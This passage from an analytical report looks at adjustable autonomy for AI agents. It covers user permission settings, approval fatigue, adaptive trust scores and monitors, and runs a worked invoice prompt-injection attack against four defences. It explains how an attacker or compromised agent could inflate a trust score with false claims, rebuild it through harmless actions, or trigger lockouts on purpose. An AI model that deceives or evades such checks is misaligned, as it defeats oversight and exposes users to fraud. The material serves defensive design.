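Finally, each level should apply to one task or account, so that trust in one area doesn't carry over to another. Yocco suggests that an email assistant could have separate settings for scheduling meetings and sending messages. In the invoice case, a company could let one agent read incoming documents without access to the bank, and let another prepare payments using only the supplier file. The drawback is the number of settings. Four levels for each of five kinds of task allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and few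 users will want to consider even ten.

### Can ordinary users judge the levels?

A serious objection to adjustable autonomy is that most people can't tell what a level permits. Anthropic's documentation lists more than 40 kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default, many of which only a programmer would understand. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users are better placed than others to weigh the risks. It seems odd to ask someone who can't judge a single shell command to judge a setting that covers thousands of them.

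The maker can offer three or four named presets and choose a safe default, so the user only has to answer a simple question, such as whether the agent may send messages on its own. Lockdown Mode shows how well this can work, because an executive deciding whether to turn it on needs to know only that they are a likely target, not how an attacker might hide data in a web address. Organisations can also choose for their members. For example, if an organisation uses Anthropic's settings for health data covered by US privacy law, Claude Code starts in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise.

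Presets help only if their names are clear, and current names often aren't. In Claude Code's settings files, the value "default" means Manual mode, which is no longer the usual default. In Edge, Strict mode replaces Microsoft's list of approved sites with a prompt for every site, so someone who chooses it to be safer has to judge sites that Microsoft had already vetted. OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, reports that a later test version of Edge also has a Light mode, which could mean either light protection or little freedom for the agent.

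OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the network, and explains what changes and when the access is appropriate. A label that appears as the user turns on a feature is more specific than the general notices in HAT-Lab, which most people overlooked. But the user still has to decide whether to allow the access, and may never have heard of prompt injection.

Presets move much of the judgement from the user to the maker, which knows the risks better but also has commercial interests. Anthropic reports that customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, whether or not that improves safety. A company that uses the agent can correct for this by setting its own limit on the agent's autonomy. A private user has no administrator to do this and depends on the maker's default unless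 they change it themselves.

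## Which autonomy levels do people choose?

Many users change the default, mostly to give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest study of the question so far, found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. The study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often.

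### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

Anthropic measured the share of Claude Code turns that users interrupted. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

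According to Anthropic, users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who has switched approvals off has to watch and step in. Anthropic takes experienced users' extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But interruptions would rise somewhat even if people watched no more closely, because they can no longer object at an approval prompt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And since the figures for automatic approval and interruption are separate averages, they don't show that the people who approve everything are the ones who watch.

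Most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, of whom 65 per cent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky command. Watching an agent works well for catching a plan that goes wrong over ten minutes, but badly for stopping a payment that takes a second.

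The rise from 20 to 40 per cent may also exaggerate how much individuals change. Both figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so users could hardly change the setting except to give it more autonomy.

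### Later figures from coding agents

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent let the agent run any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection that prompts provide.

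OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom allowed every command that began with "python". Trębacz and colleagues report that by the end of April 2026, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI came from sessions in Auto-review. A few people with long unattended jobs can account for a lot of text, so this doesn't show that most employees had chosen Auto-review.

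Much less evidence comes from outside programming. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents, about half of them for software work. A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls, but this is probably too high because the model that classified them sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, so people may supervise agents less on tasks where there is more to check.

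### What organisations say they allow

Surveys of managers give figures from 10 to 70 per cent, depending largely on the question. The highest figure comes from an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor. It quotes only a vice-president of Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches, but that doesn't show that Illumio paid for the survey.

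Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, again without naming a sponsor. The consulting firm EY (2026) published its own survey in December. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports the lowest figure, which comes from Tata Consultancy Services. EY and Tata Consultancy Services both advise companies on adopting AI.

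| Who answered | What they said their organisation allows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI takes actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes alone | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
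| The same 1,754 leaders | Agents initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| More than 1,300 executives | Agents decide alone in several business functions | 10% |

A company that has just started letting an agent reorder printer paper without approval could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the questions about material decisions and several business functions. The 70 per cent figure therefore shows that most of these organisations have dropped some approvals, but not how many approvals they dropped or for which tasks.

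Managers also answered based on what they believe. In the October survey, 84 per cent claimed they could see how AI uses their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Managers who can't see what an agent does may not know which approvals employees have switched off.

### Few people write prohibitions

Users seem to give agents extra permissions much more often than they add restrictions. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard (2026) analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 22.2 per cent, the user had given the agent standing permission to delete files. Only 1.1 per cent contained any rule forbidding an action.

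The sample probably overstates how careless developers are. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who publish them may be less careful than most, and some may keep their prohibitions in a different file. Claude Code also makes permissions easier to add than prohibitions, because it offers to save a permission when a user keeps approving the same thing, while users have to think of prohibitions themselves.

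Yan removed that difference in another part of the experiment, where "allow", "ask" and "never" were equally easy to select. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Ten of the 16 "never" rules were for private data.

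Choosing "ask" is less cautious than it sounds, because it only postpones the decision. When the agent later asked about actions that nobody had requested, these participants approved 67 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent among the people who had set no rules and decided on every action. Part of the gap could be because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That can't explain much of the gap for spending, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Nineteen of those 31 then bought the unrequested lounge pass, compared with 11 of 34 in the group without rules.

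Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. But the groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other participants, so they may have differed in other ways. Participants felt equally in control under all the designs, including the rule-setting one, which protected them least.

People describe themselves as stricter than this. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4 per cent of 107 practitioners said they refused blanket permissions, and 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Those answers describe intentions. Uptake figures for a ready-made strict mode, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, would be better evidence of what people choose than hand-written rules or stated principles.

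### Learned trust or irritation?

Users might relax their settings because they have learned from experience where the agent is reliable. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 66 per cent of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. Anthropic's own staff also stepped in less as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

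People who know their subject also delegate more. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each instruction from a novice led to about five actions and each one from an expert to about 12. The gap appeared in every kind of work, but it was smaller after the researchers controlled for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each of the four steps from novice to expert was then associated with about 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent in total.

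But Wu and colleagues found little agreement among developers on which work to hand over to agents. If developers had learned where agents are reliable, they ought to agree at least roughly. Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent could include sensible personal patterns, since people use different agents on different code, but it also includes measurement error.

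The breadth of the saved rules also suggests irritation with the prompts. Someone who trusts an agent to run tests might allow just the test command, whereas allowing it to run any Python program mainly stops the prompts. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time.

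People's choices are also weak evidence of trust, because products often offer few options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares research proposals with commercial agents, points out that often the only alternative to constant prompts is a model that reviews actions, and that users have little or no control over this model. Users who choose it may dislike both options and just find this one less annoying.

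The closest thing to a direct test is a study of people who review agents' code rather than set autonomy levels. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent between the first and second half of each person's reviews, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenth. The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would still inspect the code just as thoroughly.

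That argument is weaker than it looks, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so comments would also fall if the trust were justified. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code had improved. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to record the agent's mistakes and the number of prompts alongside each change of setting.

| What to observe | If users have learned where the agent is reliable | If prompts irritate them |
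|---|---|---|
| When they relax a setting | After good results on that kind of task | After a burst of prompts |
| What they stop checking | Actions the agent does well | Actions that cause the most prompts |
| What they do after a visible mistake | Tighten the setting | Leave it alone |
| What happens if the maker halves the prompts at random for some users | They relax settings about as often as before | They relax settings less often |

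The last row would be the most convincing, because everyone would use the same agent. Anthropic may already have the data for a rougher version. When it made auto mode the default in August 2026, new users began to see far fewer prompts. If irritation with prompts drove people to switch off all checks, a smaller share of the users who joined after the change should have done so.

Both explanations are probably true of some people. The difference matters less for security than it seems, because even well-founded trust is justified only under the conditions in which the user acquired it.

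### Why a good record says little about attacks

Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack. After 750 sessions, a user has about a 7 per cent chance of having met at least one. For the other 93 per cent of users, an agent that falls for every attack would have behaved the same as one that falls for none. A user who initially thought the two equally likely should, after 750 sessions without trouble, still put the chance of having the vulnerable agent at 48 per cent. Even this small drop from 50 per cent assumes they would have noticed a successful attack.

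By contrast, if an agent makes an obvious, ordinary mistake in one session out of 100, a user is almost certain to see at least one in 750 sessions. Users can therefore judge an agent's everyday reliability from experience, but hardly its resistance to attack. An attacker can also choose when to act, and would prefer a kind of task that users have stopped checking.

OpenAI faces the same problem on a much larger scale. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on artificial cases because the company's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In Trajectory Labs' tests with the checks switched off, planted attacks succeeded about 200 times as often against Codex as against Claude Code. Programmers use both every day for similar work, and they could not have noticed this difference from that work.

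Hearing about attacks doesn't seem to make developers more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, and the difference remained. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't add safeguards to compensate.

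### When protection depends on the user's choice

A defence that relies on users choosing strict settings will protect few of them, and it will tend to leave out experienced users, whose agents may have collected the most access. But relaxing a setting removes only as much protection as the strict setting provided. If confirmations stop 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, they stop about 11 per cent overall when 20 per cent of sessions skip them, and about 8 per cent when 40 per cent do.

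Changing the default makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a quarter of sessions run with no checks, as in June 2026, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions. Manual approval in the other sessions would stop about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89 per cent in the same experiment, would stop about 67 per cent without relying on users to be careful. These estimates combine results from different groups of people and cover only dangerous commands, not bad advice or a convincing request for a password.

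The safest arrangement is to apply the important limits whatever the user prefers. A strict mode is still worth offering to the few users who know they are likely targets.

People's choices also depend on how much access an agent starts with. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio vice-president, told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Broad access tends to stay in place because nobody has a reason to ask for less, whereas users have a reason to ask for more when an agent starts with three or four permitted actions.

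## Can a warning sign tighten the agent's limits automatically?

Software can move an agent to a stricter autonomy level when a monitor raises an alarm, a user reports a problem or the agent makes several forbidden requests in a row. This could protect the many people who never choose a strict level themselves. But the level won't change if an attack sets off no alarm, and false alarms can tire users with extra confirmation requests.

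### What sets off the change

OWASP proposes "dynamic intervention thresholds", which adjust the level of human oversight according to risk, confidence and context, but it doesn't suggest where to set them. It also recommends reducing a suspicious agent's permissions until someone has reviewed the anomaly.

Coding agents already do this in simple ways. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, and ends the run if nobody is there to answer. When an action is denied in Codex, the agent is instructed to find a materially safer method or ask the user, and OpenAI says it finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex interrupts the agent's work after three denials in a row, or ten in a rolling window of 50.

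Asking the user to confirm more actions doesn't always make an autonomy level stricter. The automated check did better than Anthropic's paid testers, so Claude Code would be safer if it kept the check running and also asked the user.

### Allowing an action only if trust covers its risk

Shi and colleagues express adaptive control as a rule. The software permits an action *a* only if

*R*(*a*) ≤ *T*

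where *R*(*a*) is the damage the action could do and *T* is the current trust in the agent's information and plan. This is the same as requiring their score, trust divided by risk, to be at least 1. When *T* falls, the agent loses its riskiest actions first.

The estimate of *T* is the product of five ratings between 0 and 1. Three concern the agent's information: how reliable its source is, how confident the model is, and whether the model reaches the same conclusion when it reasons again. The other two concern the tool the agent wants to use and how safe its output will be. The risk is the highest of three ratings, which cover how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread.

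The rule is strict because it multiplies the ratings. Five ratings of 0.9 give a *T* of only 0.59, too low for a payment with a risk of 0.6. This prevents high ratings from making up for a single low one, but it could also block a lot of legitimate work.

In one of the survey's worked examples, a web advertisement contains hidden text instructing the agent to transfer money. Trust is calculated as 0.027 and risk as 1.0. Under the survey's thresholds, the software should refuse outright, but in the example it asks the user to confirm. Refusal would be safer because people approve so many of the prompts they see.

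The rule fails if the agent can raise *T* just by claiming to have checked something. Suppose the agent tries to pay the invoice using an account number from an unverified email. With the email rated 0.4 and the plan 0.9, *T* is 0.36, which is below the payment's risk of 0.6, so the software blocks it. If the agent then writes "I have checked this account with the supplier" and the software raises the email's rating to 0.8, *T* becomes 0.72 and the payment goes through.

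Measures of the model's certainty have a similar weakness. An agent that reads a poisoned email five times will probably give the same wrong account number each time, with high confidence. These measures can help detect false claims the model has made up, but not those an attacker has planted. Shi and colleagues warn that attackers must not be able to fake low uncertainty.

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives neither the agent's messages nor the results of tool calls. OpenAI's reviewer receives the visible messages and relevant results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where an account number came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't, but it also gives a compromised agent more opportunity to mislead it.

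### A trust score that falls after each warning

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe a system whose trust score changes as the agent works. The score *t* starts at 0.8. An anomaly, such as a request that the system denies, cuts it by 30 per cent. A normal action closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1:

after an anomaly: new *t* = 0.7 × *t*

after a normal action: new *t* = *t* + 0.01 × (1 − *t*)

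Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second anomaly, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it loses all its permissions. The agent must also declare a purpose for each request, but the declaration doesn't count as proof of good intentions.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the share of successful attacks from 46 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Without an attack, task completion fell by 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. It is hard to tell from these results how much the trust score helped, because AgentCap also checks every request's purpose and the source of details such as the payee, whatever the score.

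The researchers tested the score itself under 23 settings. The agent lost all its permissions after one to ten anomalies, and the system still granted the legitimate request included in each trial. With only one such request per trial, the tests didn't measure the effect of false alarms over a working day. In the researchers' sample banking policy, the agent needs a score of at least 0.8, its starting score, to send money. One false alarm would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. For an office assistant that takes 200 actions a day, two false alarms a day would block payments about half of the time.

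*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) adapts which information the agent may rely on, rather than how often the user must confirm. It trusts only the user's request at first, then admits facts that the task needs. On AgentDyn, a set of longer simulated tasks, it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8 to 4.4 per cent. It might do much worse against the invoice fraud, because an account number is what the employee asked for.

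Both evaluations measured whether an agent carried out an attacker's instruction. Neither involved real users, so they can't show how people respond when an agent suddenly becomes stricter.

### The invoice attack against all four defences

Suppose a company uses all four defences. Its office assistant starts at the Standard level, where it may make reversible edits on its own but must ask before sending messages or paying anyone. The company then receives an invoice containing malicious instructions, and the attacker tries every available method of attack.

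| What happens | What the software observes | What changes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the invoice | Text from an outside sender | The software labels the account number as unverified | The hidden instruction reaches the model |
| The assistant gives the employee the attacker's account number | A mismatch with the supplier file, if the monitor checks answers | A warning appears beside the answer | The employee can ignore the warning and pay through the bank's website |
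| The assistant tries to put the number in the supplier file | A forbidden action | The level drops to Cautious, so all edits need confirmation | Any harmful action the employee approves |
| The assistant asks to pay the attacker, then asks again after a refusal | A repeated request for the same payee | A cool-down starts, and a further refusal can trigger a lockout | The first request, if the employee approves it |
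| The employee reports the assistant | A report with the logs attached | The task pauses, and the company can block the invoice for all its agents | Payments already made |

The attacker needs to do only what the second row describes. A careful attacker would avoid the forbidden edit and the repeated requests, which give the software its clearest warnings.

When the monitor detects the mismatch, the software should block the agent from paying that account until someone has called the supplier. This is better than a general move to a stricter level, which would ask the employee to confirm 40 harmless edits and do nothing about the suspicious number.

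### Why the miss rates don't multiply

Four defences that each miss 26 per cent of attacks will together miss 0.26⁴, or about 0.5 per cent, only if they fail independently. This means that an attack that gets past one defence is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next.

Suppose instead that 80 per cent of attacks are crude and 20 per cent are convincing. Each defence misses 10 per cent of the crude ones and 90 per cent of the convincing ones. Its overall miss rate is still 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26 per cent, but the share that gets past all four is

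0.8 × 0.1⁴ + 0.2 × 0.9⁴ = 13 per cent

That is almost 30 times the first estimate. An attacker who sent only convincing messages would succeed 66 per cent of the time.

The invoice fraud is convincing because a plausible account number in a single polite answer stays within the rate limit, looks normal to a statistical monitor and gives the employee no reason to report anything. The number also looks right when the employee is asked to confirm it.

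Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives some evidence that the testers and an automated check tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 937 of the commands and the testers blocked 143, only six of which the check had missed. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed. Using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone and 90.5 per cent if the two had failed independently. The overlap made little difference here because the testers caught so few commands, but it would matter more with two good reviewers.

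Defences are more likely to fail independently if they use different evidence. In auto mode, one model scans incoming text for injected instructions, while another judges the agent's actions without seeing that text. An attacker has to get past both. A supplier file that the agent can't edit offers similar protection.

### What false alarms cost

If the monitor checks all 200 of the office assistant's daily actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it raises about two false alarms a day. If each alarm makes the level stricter for long enough to add ten confirmations, the user sees 20 extra prompts a day. The Standard level normally produces ten, so the total triples to 30. In general,

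extra prompts per day = actions checked × false positive rate × prompts added per alarm

These prompts add to the approval fatigue the system is supposed to prevent. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but that experiment covered only single sessions, so it can't show how 30 prompts a day would affect someone over a month.

Checking only the ten messages and payments would cut the extra prompts to about one a day if the false positive rate stayed the same. The actual number would probably be nearer three, since monitors tend to flag harmless requests more often when they involve something sensitive.

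The software could also wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 5,000 working days. In practice they cluster, because one unusual but legitimate task can cause several. More importantly, waiting for three alarms lets through an attack that needs only one request.

Even a useful monitor can raise alarms fairly often. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that at the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions in one team's analysis included at least one denial. If every denial had brought back manual approval, about one session in ten would have become slower. Vorwerck, whose account Anthropic published, doesn't say how many of the denials were justified.

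Some responses cost the user much less than extra confirmations. The table assumes two false alarms in an eight-hour day.

| Response to an alarm | Cost of the false alarms | Effect on a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action and let the agent try another way | Two retries, usually without a prompt | Stops that action, but a compromised agent can try again |
| Delay the payment for an hour | Two late payments | Gives someone time to check, but does nothing if nobody looks |
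| Call the supplier on a known number | About ten minutes, at five minutes a call | Exposes a false account number |
| Remove the payment tool until someone reviews the alarm | The user makes the day's payments by hand | Stops the agent from paying, but not from giving bad advice |
| Suspend the agent for an hour | About 50 of the day's 200 actions | Stops the agent, but not a payment the user makes elsewhere |

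A weak signal, such as activity at an unusual hour, justifies at most a delay or a single refusal. Fully suspending the agent makes more sense after strong evidence, such as an attempt to use a decoy password.

Users can also tighten the agent's limits for a risky task before anything looks wrong. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live systems. This avoids false alarms because he decides by the type of work, but it depends on the user remembering to switch.

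### Who may restore the earlier level?

Before the agent gets its permissions back, someone has to remove the cause of the alarm. If the poisoned invoice is still in the conversation or the agent's memory, the attack can resume. OWASP recommends restoring the memory to an earlier, validated state. The user should also start a new conversation without the invoice.

Good behaviour after an alarm is weak evidence that the cause has gone. With AgentCap's default settings, an attacker could have the agent perform 79 harmless actions after each failed attempt. The score would return to 0.8 every time, so the agent would never lose its permission to make changes. A time limit on the restriction has the same weakness, since the attacker can wait. Automatic recovery is reasonable for reversible edits, but payments and messages should stay restricted until a person has reviewed the alarm.

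That person should make a separate decision to restore the level. According to an unofficial guide to Claude Code, a manual approval after the fallback resets the count of blocked actions and resumes auto mode. If so, someone who approves a prompt out of habit also restores the agent's autonomy, perhaps without realising it.

The agent must never be able to clear an alarm. A user can reasonably clear an alarm about their own calendar, but an employee whom the agent has deceived is a poor judge of a suspicious payment. A company should give that decision to a colleague who can see the evidence and check the supplier's account independently. Private users often have no such colleague, so their software could impose a waiting period and show them exactly what caused the alarm.

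A system that can relax its limits as well as tighten them also needs some fixed limits, because an attacker could make the agent behave well for weeks before requesting the payment they want. In Claude Code, for example, Anthropic applies "deny" rules in every mode, even the one that skips most checks.

Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose to disable an agent. AgentCap counts denied requests as anomalies, so an agent that tries to follow three forbidden instructions could lose all its permissions. In the tests without AgentCap, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 46 per cent of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about seven poisoned emails on average to trigger three denials, if the emails arrived close together. A competitor could disable a company's purchasing agent this way on the day of a deadline.

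To make this harder, the software can trace each alarm to its source and quarantine the emails before it restricts the agent. A fresh copy of the agent that has never read them can then continue the work. If the new copy also makes forbidden requests, the emails probably aren't the cause, and the company has a better reason to suspend the agent.
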